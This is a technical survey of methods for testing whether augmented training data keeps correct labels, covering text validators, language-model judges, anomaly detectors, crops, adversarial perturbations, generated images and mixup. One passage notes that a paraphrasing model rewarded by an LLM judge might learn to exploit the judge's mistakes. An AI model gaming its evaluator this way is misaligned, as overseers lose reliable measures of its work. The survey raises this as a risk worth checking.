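An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a variant, a program runs the model in both directions and accepts the variant if the variant and its source each follow from the other. Checking both directions matters because "The food was good" follows from "The food was good and cheap", but not the other way round.

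Testing whether the original text and its variant each follow from the other should catch a negation that a similarity check misses, since "The food was not good" contradicts "The food was good". But two texts can follow from each other and still need different labels, as "I'm" and "I am" do in the contraction task. The test can also reject a variant whose meaning has changed but whose label has not. When the label is about content, a program can avoid this second problem by testing whether a statement of the label, such as "This review is positive", follows from the variant.

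Entailment models can also misjudge the kinds of change they should catch. Frias tested one on two sets of rewritten instructions. On the first set, it scored a faithful rewrite above an unfaithful one 83% of the time. On the second set, which came from a separate writing session, this fell to 53%. The confidence interval was 36% to 71%, so the model may have done no better than chance.

Zhang also tested several ready-made fact-checkers, which use the same idea to decide whether a source supports a claim. Of the 1,500 summaries in the test, 333 were correct, and the rest contained mistakes, such as a 92% conversion rate reported as 9.2%, or claims that weren't in the source. One fact-checker, VeriFastScore, scored the same as a rule that accepts every summary. Another, Granite Guardian, accepted none of the correct ones. Both were designed for general fact-checking, so a validator's reputation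 on one task is a poor guide to how it will handle small changes to numbers and units.

### Language-model judges

A language-model judge is a general model that receives written criteria, the source and the variant, and returns a decision. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one to check paraphrases of factual questions, where the label is the correct answer. They instructed the judge, DeepSeek-V3, to work out what the paraphrase was asking and reject it if it added a condition or changed a key fact, such as a name, date or number. Otherwise, the judge had to decide whether the paraphrase kept the original question's intent and return 1 or 0.

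A comparison of the judge with people used paraphrases of questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. At least three graduate students labelled each of 500 pairs, with five paraphrases for each of 100 questions. The students saw only the original question and the paraphrase, and the majority label decided each pair. Counting one paraphrase per question, the students accepted 83%. On the full set of questions, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87%, and two other language models accepted 84% and 86%.

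These acceptance rates don't show how often people and the judge agreed on individual paraphrases. If people reject 17% of a set and a judge rejects 13%, they could disagree on as few as 4% of the pairs or as many as 30%, depending on whether they reject the same ones. With 100 questions, the confidence interval for the human acceptance rate is about 74% to 89%. The comparison makes it unlikely that the judge was far too lenient overall, but it can't show how many questions with a changed meaning the judge accepted.

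This judge also needed checking because Yu and colleagues had used DeepSeek-V3's decisions as part of the reward when training their paraphrasing model, so the model could have learned to write paraphrases that exploited the judge's mistakes. The other two language models were not used in the training and accepted almost as many paraphrases, which suggests that any such effect was small. But language models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

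Language models can also label examples from scratch. Zhang had two models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, each assign one of five labels to the 1,500 summaries. Their labels matched on 1,360, and a third model, Claude Opus 4.7, chose the label for the other 140. One of the paper's researchers then labelled 50 random summaries without seeing the models' labels, and matched the final label on 47 (94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 98%). The other three differed only in which of two kinds of error the summary contained, so the researcher's labels and the final labels matched on whether each of the 50 summaries was correct.

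Using models from two companies reduces the risk that a model will approve its own work, but the risk remained here because Claude Haiku 4.5 had also written the summaries. In the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.973 out of 1, but it had decided which labels were correct for the 140 disputed summaries. Its score on those summaries therefore measures agreement with its own decisions. GPT-5.5 had no part in the labelling and scored 0.951, still far above the 0.295 of the best ready-made fact-checker.

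A judge can also imitate blind relabelling. Researchers can give the judge only the variant and the original labelling question, then compare its answer with the inherited label, instead of asking it whether the variant "means the same" as its source.

### Detectors of unusual inputs

Some validators look for variants that don't resemble the training data. A common kind uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder, E, compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder, D, tries to rebuild the image from them. After training on ordinary images, the networks usually rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. In its simplest form, the reconstruction error for an image z is

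r(z) = ‖z − D(E(z))‖²

and the validator rejects a variant if r(T(x)) is above a threshold. The inherited label appears nowhere in this calculation. A house number that has changed from a 5 to a realistic 1 should pass as easily as one that is still a 5.

Riccio and Tonella, whose house number experiment appeared earlier, compared two validators of this kind with human judgement. SelfOracle fits a statistical distribution to the reconstruction errors of the training images, then sets the threshold so that it should reject only a chosen share of ordinary images, here 0.01%. DAIV uses a related score that also accounts for the decoder's uncertainty, and sets the threshold that best separates the training images from a set of unrelated ones. For handwritten digits, the unrelated images were pictures of clothing.

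They tested the validators on images from five programs, all of which search for images that a classifier gets wrong:

- DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers parts of an image.
- DLFuzz adds slight noise.
- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of an image generator, which then draws a new image.
- DeepJanus converts a digit into curves and moves the points that control them.

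Each program made 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, starting from images of a 5. All except DeepJanus also made 20 photographs, starting from images of pizzas. Two of the 220 participants assessed each image. For the digits and house numbers, they chose one of the ten digits or said that the image didn't show one. As before, the results leave out images on which the two people disagreed.

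On average, the validators matched people 78% of the time on whether an image was recognisable. Part of this agreement came from both validators accepting every photograph, so their 87% average accuracy on photographs was simply the average share that people found recognisable. For example, they accepted all of Sinvad's photographs, although people judged only 60% of them valid. Riccio and Tonella suggest that the autoencoders had learned so many small features from the varied training photographs that they could rebuild almost anything, including a meaningless patchwork of familiar textures.

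Checking whether an image was recognisable was also a poor way to tell if its label was true. The table shows the results for house numbers. The last column covers only images that people judged valid.

| Program | Accepted by DAIV | Accepted by SelfOracle | Judged valid by people | Still showed a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
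| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |

On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images kept their label. All of Sinvad's images passed both validators, although very few kept their label. The validators rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's images, most of which had false labels. They rejected them because the digits were black and white and the training photographs were in colour, not because the labels were false.

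For handwritten digits, filtering with DAIV would have made the dataset's labels worse by removing many correctly labelled images and keeping many mislabelled ones. DAIV rejected about 60% of DLFuzz's images, although people found that 99% of the valid ones had kept their label. DLFuzz's noise had left specks on backgrounds that were plain black in the training data. DAIV accepted 97% of Sinvad's digits, which had clean backgrounds, but only 58% of the valid ones had kept their label.

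The study started from only one digit and one kind of photograph. For the reason given earlier, its exact rates don't apply to ordinary augmentation, but these validators wouldn't use the label there either.

A circular filter, which keeps an image only if the classifier under test assigns it to the inherited class, would have rejected all of these images, because the programs searched for images that the classifier got wrong. The rejected images would have included the DLFuzz digits, almost all of which had correct labels.

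### Sending uncertain images to people

A validator doesn't have to decide every case. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, introduce HiL-TV, which asks people about the images it is unsure of. It works as follows:

1. People label a small set of source and variant pairs as valid or invalid.
2. For each pair, a program calculates 13 measures of how much the images differ, including differences in pixels, texture and the features that a neural network extracts.
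3. A simple classifier learns to predict validity from these measures, and labels every remaining pair for which its confidence is above a threshold.
4. People label a random batch of the pairs that are left, the classifier trains again with the new labels, and the process repeats until every pair has a label.

The researchers tested HiL-TV on 6,493 pictures of South Korean power equipment, which an image generator had altered to show rain, fog or snow. It labelled 96% of the set correctly when people supplied 19.5% of the labels, and 99% when they supplied 43%. The second test used 1,574 small photographs and asked people whether each showed a car. A variant counted as valid if people gave the same answer for it as for its source. People had to label 48.8% of these images for HiL-TV to reach 96%.

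These accuracy figures count every image labelled by people as correct, so all the mistakes are among the automatic labels. About 5% of those labels were wrong in the first test and 8% in the second. The human answers were simulated from stored labels, so real annotators' mistakes would add to the total.

The power equipment images show why the choice of people matters too. Two trained labellers could spot distorted or nonsensical pictures, but couldn't reliably tell whether a defect such as a cracked insulator had survived the alteration. Ghobari and colleagues therefore had experts from the company that supplied the images review every picture the labellers passed.

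If people review only the cases the validator is uncertain about, they will miss its confident mistakes. For example, a similarity check that scores a reversed instruction 0.96 would never refer it to a person. People should therefore also label a random sample of the variants that the validator accepts with confidence.

### Calibrating a validator against people

A validator needs testing on the same change, strength and labelling question for which researchers plan to use it. One way to do this is:

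1. Draw a random sample of the actual variants and have people relabel them without seeing the inherited labels or the validator's decisions. Flips may be rare, so a sample that is large enough to estimate the flip rate can still be too small to test the validator. If 300 variants contain 15 flips and the validator catches 12, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 55% to 93%.

2. Add controls that separate the label from the wording. Frias used four rewrites of each source text: one with few changed words and the same decision, one with few changed words and the opposite decision, and the same two with many changed words. A validator that only measures wording will score well on some of these and badly on others. Without the matching, Frias found, a test could make even a useful embedding model look worse than guessing.

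3. Choose the threshold on one part of the data and measure performance on another, keeping all variants of a source in the same part. If possible, the second part should come from a different writer or generator. Frias tried to repair the similarity check by combining the score with a measure of word overlap. Balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the texts used to fit the combination, but 0.53 on texts from a separate writing session.

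4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each change and, where there are enough examples, each class. The correction described in the previous section turns them into a flip rate. They also give the share of false labels that will remain among the accepted variants:

   f(1 − sensitivity) / [f(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − f) × specificity]

   With a flip rate f of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, this is about 3.4%.

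5. Read the good variants that the validator rejected. If they have something in common, such as converted units or noisy backgrounds, filtering will remove that kind of example from the dataset.

6. Repeat the test after any change to the augmentation, the validator or the labelling question. This includes updates to a language model used as a judge, since a new version may make different mistakes under the same instructions.

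## Testing image changes: crops, distortions and generated pictures

Many image changes can vary in strength. A crop can keep 90% of a photograph or 10%, a rotation can be 5 degrees or 150, and an image generator can retouch a picture or redraw it completely. Researchers can use a strength-response test to find out how strong a change can be before people stop giving the original label. The test works like a drug trial that gives different doses to different groups.

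### Labelling the same change at several strengths

Let T_s be a change applied at strength s. For each class c, the test estimates

k_c(s) = P[O(T_s(x)) = y | y = c]

which is the share of variants of that class that keep their label at that strength. One way to run it is:

1. Choose about five strengths, from no change at all to somewhat beyond the planned maximum. The unaltered images give the baseline disagreement.
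2. Show each person a given source image at only one strength.
3. Ask the original labelling question, with "none of these" and "cannot tell" as options, and record the answer itself, not just whether it matched the inherited label.
4. Plot the answers for each class, then collect more labels around the strengths where they begin to shift.
5. Set a maximum strength for each class, or use the lowest of these limits for every class.

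Recording the answers matters because two image changes can produce the same curve for different reasons. Blurring a photograph of a dog should change people's answers from "dog" to "cannot tell", while turning a handwritten 6 upside down should change them from "6" to "9".

Augmentation programs usually choose the strength at random, so the rate of label loss for a whole dataset is an average over all the strengths used. Suppose a program keeps between 8% and 100% of each photograph's area, with every value equally likely. Half the crops that keep less than 20% lose their label, and all larger crops keep theirs. The small crops make up 13% of all crops, so about 6.5% of all crops lose their label. A random sample of crops would show the 6.5%, but only a breakdown by strength would show that raising the minimum to 20% solves the problem.

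Testing a change at a single strength can therefore mislead. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) compared 50 image changes for testing systems that search for similar pictures. They tried each change at only one strength and warn that the results may differ at others. They also note that a change that destroys an image's category can't reveal a fault in the system, while a very weak one makes the test trivial.

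### How often a random crop misses the object

Programs that train image classifiers commonly crop each photograph at random and resize the result. The standard settings for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, allow a crop to cover as little as 8% of the photograph. The crop keeps the photograph's label whatever it shows, so if a photograph is labeled "ox", a crop showing only the barn behind the animal is also labeled "ox" in training.

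Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, measured how often crops miss the labelled object. They took 100 random crops from each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and compared each crop with a box drawn around the object. Their measure was intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the crop and the box divided by the total area they cover:

IoU = area(crop ∩ box) / area(crop ∪ box)

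They found that 8% of the crops didn't overlap the box at all, and only 23.5% had an IoU above 0.5.

The 8% is a reasonable first estimate of how often cropping removes the object completely. The other figure is easy to misread, because a low IoU doesn't mean the label is false. If a cat fills a photograph, a crop of its face that covers a quarter of the picture has an IoU of only 0.25, but people would still call it a cat. A crop can also overlap the box and show only the tip of a tail. To find out how much of an object people need to see to recognize it, researchers would have to ask them to label crops with different amounts of overlap.

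People can't label every crop in a training set, since the program makes new ones each time it goes through the photographs. Even labelling whole photographs thoroughly is slow. Yun and colleagues cite an earlier project in which five experts took more than three months to label 2,000 images with every class that applied. Their own method, ReLabel, uses a strong classifier instead:

1. The classifier normally averages its findings over the whole photograph before it gives an answer. ReLabel removes this step, which leaves a grid of 15 by 15 cells with separate scores for the classes in each cell.
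2. The program stores the grid once for each photograph.
3. Whenever training uses a crop, the program averages the scores of the cells inside it and converts them into a soft label.

A crop that contains part of the ox and part of the barn can then have a label split between the two. When a crop lay outside the object's bounding box, the highest probability in its soft label averaged less than 0.6, so the labels were less certain where the object was absent.

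ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, reached 77.5% accuracy with the original labels and 78.9% with ReLabel. Yun and colleagues also tried simpler versions of ReLabel. When the strong classifier chose a single label for each whole photograph, accuracy stayed at 77.5%, so replacing the human labels with a model's did not help by itself. Accuracy rose to 78.4% when the classifier chose a single label for each crop.

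The comparison suggests that many inherited crop labels were false or incomplete, but it doesn't show how many. ReLabel's labels came from a model, and their quality depended on which model. With labels from a weaker classifier, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 76.1%, below its accuracy with the original labels.

### When bad crops of one class harm another

In 2022, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported that strong random cropping raised average accuracy on ImageNet but reduced accuracy for some classes by up to 20%. They stopped applying random crops to the classes that had lost accuracy, but this didn't fix the problem.

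*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, using cars and wheels as an example. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". A classifier trained on many such crops learns to label wheels as cars. Its accuracy then falls on photographs from the class "wheel", even though that class's training labels were correct. The false labels are on the crops of cars, so those crops need to change.

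To find such classes, Kirichenko and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with different minimum crop sizes and looked for classes whose false positives increased most under strong cropping. A false positive here is a photograph of another class that the classifier wrongly assigns to the given class. For 50 of these classes, they then chose the crop size that gave the fewest false positives and missed photographs of the class combined. The table compares this approach with other ways of cropping.

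| Cropping during training | Accuracy on all 1,000 classes | On the 50 most harmed classes | On the other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops as small as 8% for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Crops no smaller than 60% for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No random crops for classes that lost accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted crops for the 50 classes with the largest rise in false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

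The third row is the remedy Balestriero and colleagues had tried, and it made the harmed classes much worse. In the car example, it would stop cropping photographs of wheels but keep producing wheel pictures labelled "car". Adjusting the crops of the confusing classes instead recovered about half the accuracy the harmed classes had lost, with almost no loss for the others.

Some of the apparent harm came from the original labels. For example, ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and a classifier that chooses one when the label is the other hasn't really made a mistake. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored their models with revised labels, which people had checked and which allow several correct answers for one photograph. The number of classes that lost more than four percentage points of accuracy fell from 83 to 37. Strong cropping had cut accuracy on "barn spider"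 from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the revised ones accuracy on that class was highest with the strongest crops.

In the most affected classes, about 16% of the confusions were between nearly identical classes like these. Another 21% involved things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. A crop can flip the label in these cases by showing the mortarboard without the gown. About 53% were between similar objects, such as a violin and a cello, where a close-up might not show which instrument it is. The remaining 10% were between unrelated classes, such as "bath towel" and "pillow".

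All of this evidence is indirect, because it comes from classifier accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues advise anyone who trains with strong augmentation to train a second model with milder augmentation and compare both kinds of error for each class. Researchers could find the same problem before any training by having people label a sample of crops from each class and counting how often each class's crops receive each answer. A large number of "wheel" answers for crops of cars would show that the car class contains false labels and that these are likely to harm the wheel class.

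### Using human recognition curves to soften labels

Psychologists have already measured how recognition declines as some distortions get stronger. Liu, Yan and colleagues drew on one such study for Soft Augmentation, a 2023 method that makes a crop's label less certain as the crop becomes more severe. In that study, people identified partly hidden objects. Their accuracy stayed high when a moderate part of the object was hidden, then fell towards chance as more was hidden.

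Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, describe a simple curve with this shape. If φ is the strength of the change, from 0 to 1, and K is the number of classes, the probability assigned to the inherited label is

p(φ) = 1 − φ²(1 − 1/K)

With 100 classes, the inherited label gets a probability of 0.96 when a fifth of the image is hidden, 0.75 when half is hidden and 0.37 when four fifths are hidden. The other classes share the rest. When the whole image is hidden, every class gets the same probability, 0.01.

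This treats every image and class alike. Hiding half a photograph may remove a small bird but leave a large elephant easy to recognise. Sharing the remaining probability equally also suits invalid variants better than flips. An upside-down 6 should be labelled 9, but the formula would give 9 the same probability as 3 or 7.

Researchers may also lack a suitable curve. Siedel and colleagues wanted to soften labels for TrivialAugment, a popular program that applies one of 14 types of change to each image. They found usable human results for rotation and contrast, which they also applied to slanting and brightness, but found none for sharpness or colour. As substitutes, they considered the accuracy of a trained classifier and several measures of image similarity, but for rotation these gave very different curves from the human results. Researchers will often need to run their own tests of how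 people respond to a particular change.

Softening the labels of random crops raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 76.6% to 78.0%. When training also used TrivialAugment, accuracy rose only from 80.2% to 80.5%, which could be chance. Applying the human curves to TrivialAugment's own changes didn't help either. But on another dataset, TinyImageNet, softened crops still added 1.1 points with TrivialAugment, compared with 1.4 without it. On CIFAR-100 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, softened crops reduced accuracy from 46.1% to 43.5%.

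Siedel and colleagues suggest that a varied mixture of changes already prevents the overconfidence that soft labels are meant to reduce. That would explain the smaller gain, but it wouldn't make the inherited labels more accurate. A later section covers whether softening false labels is better than discarding the images.

### Small changes to pixels can still change the label

People who test classifiers against deliberate attacks often limit how far each pixel may change, and assume that any image within the limit keeps its label. Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption by asking 40 people to label 100 images of handwritten digits each, half of them unaltered. In the altered images, each pixel could change by at most 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the image, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The researchers made some of the altered images with a program and others by hand. The table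 shows how often at least 70% of people chose the same new digit.

| Maximum change to each pixel | Altered by a program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone who saw the unaltered digits gave the same answer for 98 of 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so few of the label flips among the altered digits could be due to careless answers. In a separate set with a limit on the number of changed pixels, 55 of 100 digits flipped. The changes that flipped them altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

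This is a strength-response test with two strengths, and it shows that pixel distance is a poor measure of strength. At the same limit of 0.4, the share of flips was more than twice as high for the images made by hand. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, adding faint random noise to a photograph of a goldfinch moves it as far from the original as replacing the bird with a pineapple. All the altered digits were deliberate attempts to change the label, so random noise within the same limits would probably flip far fewer labels. But these limits can't guarantee that the label is preserved, because a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

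The mistake can affect even a mathematically proven guarantee. Another team had proved that its classifier would give the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change within the limit of 0.4. On digits altered by the program at this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only about 60% of the time. On digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered only agreement with the original labels, many of which were wrong for the altered digits.

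Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem in the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They altered the 10,000 test images to fool their best classifier, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference researchers often call imperceptible. They kept the 2,629 images that fooled the classifier. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled these images and rated their confidence as high or low.

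The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelers (three people and a classifier) gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images, or about 28%, were invalid. In the 39% of invalid images that were flips, most of the people and the classifier gave the same wrong label, and the image often clearly showed an animal or vehicle of that class. The rest showed no clear object.

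The 28% applies only to images that had fooled the classifier. If all the other images kept their labels, the rate for the full set would be about 7%, but nobody labelled them. The rule was also lenient, since one confident person could make an image valid even if everyone else disagreed. Requiring 70% agreement would have rejected more images. But some photographs were hard to recognise even before they were altered. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions, and their average accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images.

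### Checking generated pictures with people

A generated picture can be sharp and convincing but show the wrong thing. A detector that rejects pictures unlike the training data can easily miss this, as with the house numbers described earlier.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation*, generated pictures of things that AI models often fail to recognise, including newly discovered species. For each one, a program listed features that distinguish it from whatever the model had mistaken it for, then prompted an image generator to include them. The program discarded any picture in which an AI model couldn't find all those features.

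Three people checked 100 pairs of a generated picture and a feature it should show, and confirmed the feature in 84% of them. The baseline was 93%, for real photographs of the same species or object. In control photographs, which showed the things the model had confused with the targets, people reported the distinguishing features only 14% of the time.

The gap of nine percentage points suggests that generation lost some detail, although with only 100 pairs in each set it could be partly chance. The gap isn't a flip rate, because nobody asked which species the picture showed. A generated bird might have the requested blue feathers but the beak of another species, or it might lack one feature and still be easy to identify.

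An adjustable generator also allows a strength-response test. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used StyleGAN2, a program that draws each image from a list of numbers, w. They moved this list towards the average list, w̄, using the formula

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

When ψ is 1, nothing changes. Lower values regularise the generator, making its images more typical and less varied. For each setting, two people judged whether each of 25 handwritten digits was a valid example of its intended class.

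| Value of ψ | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits that people accepted | 44% | 48% | 64% | 56% | 80% | 68% |

Regularising the generator raised acceptance from 44% to as much as 80%. The trend is probably real, but 25 images per setting are too few to establish which setting is best. The Wilson interval is about 27% to 63% for the lowest result and 61% to 91% for the highest, so the differences between neighbouring settings may be chance. The accepted digits were also more alike at a setting of 0.6 than at 1.0, which makes them less useful as new data.

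As with the house numbers, the researchers searched for images that changed a classifier's answer, so ordinary generated digits would probably match their intended class more often. The two people judging the images knew the intended class, so their labels weren't blind. They could only answer yes or no, so the results don't distinguish images that showed a different digit from images that showed no valid digit.

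### Class details that generators lose

Many recent methods edit real photographs with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. They add noise to a photograph, and the model then removes it while following a text description such as "a photo of a cat". Adding more noise makes the edit stronger. At low strength the result is nearly a copy, and at high strength it may keep little of the original.

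Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these methods in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*. Strong edits worked well when the classes were broad, such as "hamster" or "throne". On Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, classifier accuracy rose from 55% with the weakest edits to 65% with the strongest.

With bird species, however, strong edits by a generator that had no extra training on the species produced distorted birds, unrelated pictures and convincing birds of the wrong species. Most people could reject the first two kinds, but only someone who knows birds would notice the third. The researchers therefore used very weak edits with these generators, which protected the labels but added little new information. Generated medical images of blood cells had a similar problem. The cells had roughly the right structure, but the generator often got wrong the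 details that determine cell type, such as the shape of the nucleus and the staining around it.

Generated pictures did more harm when the labels were more specific. Li and colleagues used one collection of photographs of animals, plants and fungi, labelled at three increasingly broad levels, with 810 species, 339 families and 123 orders. Pictures generated with a method called Diff-Aug reduced accuracy by 9.0 percentage points for species, 3.9 for families and 0.4 for orders. One would expect this if the generator often drew a different species within the same order, because the order label would still be true even though the species label was false.

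Better-looking pictures didn't solve the problem. The researchers tested three versions of the generator Stable Diffusion on bird species, with five real photographs of each species. Without generated pictures, accuracy was 52%. Pictures from version 1.5 raised it to 60%, but pictures from the newer versions 2.1 and 3.5 lowered it to 49% and 45%. The newer versions drew sharper pictures but tended to lose details such as the colour of the head feathers and the shape of the beak. All three versions date from 2022 to 2024, so current generators may do better. The researchers also used the same procedure to train each version on the birds, which may have suited the oldest version best.

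Li and colleagues judged the methods by classifier accuracy and by looking at examples. Lower accuracy can have causes other than false labels, such as unnatural backgrounds. To separate these causes, bird experts could label pictures from each generator at several edit strengths, judging species and order separately.

Another approach is to change some parts of a picture more than others. In *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets*, Xiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) make mild changes to the part that determines the class, such as rotating it by 5 to 20 degrees, and use a generator to create a new background. Their method beat the best earlier method of its kind by an average of 4.5 percentage points on six sets of ordinary photographs and 2.5 points on three medical sets.

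Redrawing only part of a picture should preserve more labels than redrawing all of it, but only if the program protects the right area. For pets and flowers, the program uses a model to find the object's outline. Textures and medical images often have no clear outline, so there it protects the areas that influenced a classifier's answer. If the classifier relies on the wrong details, the program may protect those and redraw the ones a doctor would need. The last steps of generation also process the whole picture with no area protected, so a small but important detail could still change. Relabelling the finished pictures would reveal both problems, though specialists would have to relabel the medical ones.

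## Testing the labels of blended examples

Cropped and rotated images keep their source's label, but a program that blends examples usually calculates a new label from the source labels. Researchers need to check whether that label is correct, which depends on what it is meant to represent.

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced the best-known method. It picks two training examples at random and blends their inputs and their labels with the same mixing weight, λ:

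x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Each y is a list with a 1 for the recorded class and a 0 for every other class. Suppose the program blends a cat photograph with a dog photograph, using λ = 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat photograph and 100 in the dog photograph becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The label becomes 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

The program draws a new λ for each pair from a distribution with one setting, α. When α is 1, every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and when α is small, most blends consist almost entirely of one example. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues improved accuracy with α between 0.1 and 0.4, but large values made the model fit its training data poorly. On CIFAR-10, with α set to 1, mixup cut one network's error rate from 5.6% to 4.2%.

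They justified the label by arguing that a model's output should change simply between training examples, and that a straight line is about the simplest way it could change. This is an assumption about how models should behave, and people may see something quite different in the blend.

### What "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog" could mean

The same numbers can make different claims, and each needs its own test.

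| What the label claims | How to test it | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe: 70% of each pixel's value came from the cat | Check the program | The weights match |
| Degree of belief: a person would be 70% sure of "cat" | Ask each person for a probability for every class | The probabilities for "cat" average about 0.7 |
| Share of people: 70% would say "cat" | Ask each person for one class, with "none of these" and "cannot tell" as options | About 70% choose "cat" |

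People's average belief in a label can differ widely from the share of people who choose it. If 20 people are each 70% sure that they see a cat, all 20 will answer "cat" when they have to choose, so the average belief is 0.7 but the share is 1.

If O now stands for the soft label that people would give, mixup's claim about people is

O(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂) = λO(x₁) + (1 − λ)O(x₂)

The right-hand side uses soft labels for the source images too. Suppose 10% of people see a dog in the cat photograph and everyone sees a dog in the dog photograph. A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph should then be labeled 0.63 cat and 0.37 dog. Standard mixup would still label it 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, because it uses a single recorded class for each source.

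Testing the share for one blend takes many people. If 14 out of 20 say "cat", the 95% Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85%. Researchers can pool many blends with the same λ, but errors in opposite directions may then cancel out.

A weaker claim is that the weights rank blends correctly even if their exact values are wrong, so that a blend with more cat in it looks more like a cat. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) notes that ranking-based training methods presume that mixup's exact labels are unreliable. Researchers can test the ranking by asking people which of two blends of the same sources looks more like a cat.

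### How people judged blends of small photographs

In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022), Collins, Bhatt and colleagues asked 159 people about blends of CIFAR-10 photographs. For one task, they made 11 images from each of 249 pairs of photographs, varying the blending weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They told 70 participants which classes they had blended and asked them to pick the image that 100 other workers would probably see as an even mixture. Some moved through the images in order, while others saw all 11 at once, shuffled.

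The average choice was close to the true midpoint, but individual choices often differed from it. For 101 pairs, the chosen weight was at least 0.15 away from 0.5 in at least one version of the task. Only nine pairs were that far off in every version. Each pair received about eight judgements on average, and people who saw a pair again typically changed their choice by 0.1. Much of the disagreement could therefore be noise, so the nine consistent pairs are the better evidence that mixup's midpoint is sometimes wrong.

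In the other main task, 81 people saw finished blends, each with the names of its two classes, and used a slider to estimate the mixture that other people would report. They used a second slider to estimate how confident those people would be. The task included 2,070 blends, 46 for each of the 45 possible pairs of classes, with weights of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9.

The typical answer for an even blend was again about right. Across all the weights, however, the answers roughly followed an S-shaped curve rather than the straight line that mixup assumes. They changed slowly near the ends and quickly in the middle. Psychologists have found similar curves when they gradually turn one face or shape into another.

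Some blends were far from the curve. People judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 0.99 bird and 0.01 cat, and an even blend of a car and a bird to be 0.87 car. They judged a blend of 0.25 dog and 0.75 aeroplane to be closer to even than it was, with an average answer of 0.42 dog. For a few pairs of classes, adding more of one class lowered its average score. Just over two people judged each blend on average, so one odd answer could have caused some of these results.

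Reported confidence averaged 0.79 for blends with a weight of 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.63 for even blends. It was also lower when both sources were ambiguous according to Peterson and colleagues' soft labels. A mixup label doesn't record this uncertainty. An even blend gets 0.5 and 0.5 whether people clearly see two animals in it or can't make out anything.

### What people see when nobody names the sources

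People in both tasks were told which classes to look for, so their answers show how well they can work out how an example was blended, but not whether the blend looks like something else.

Collins and colleagues ran a pilot with eight people and 100 blended images. Participants knew that the images were combinations but not which classes were in them. They named the class they thought others would find most probable and gave it a percentage. They could also add a second class, and they ruled out any they thought were definitely absent. On average, they assigned 38.3% of the probability to classes that were in neither source image.

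That figure is probably too high as a measure of what people reported seeing, because the scoring gave some probability to every class that a participant hadn't ruled out. Also, only two people labelled each blend. But some participants chose classes from neither source, and a two-class label gives those classes zero probability.

The CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that many are hard to recognise even before blending. Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, used larger photographs from ImageNet. They showed 300 people equal blends of two photographs, each for a tenth of a second, and asked them to type whatever they saw. People named only one of the two photographs in 70.5% of trials, both in 6.0% and neither in 23.2%.

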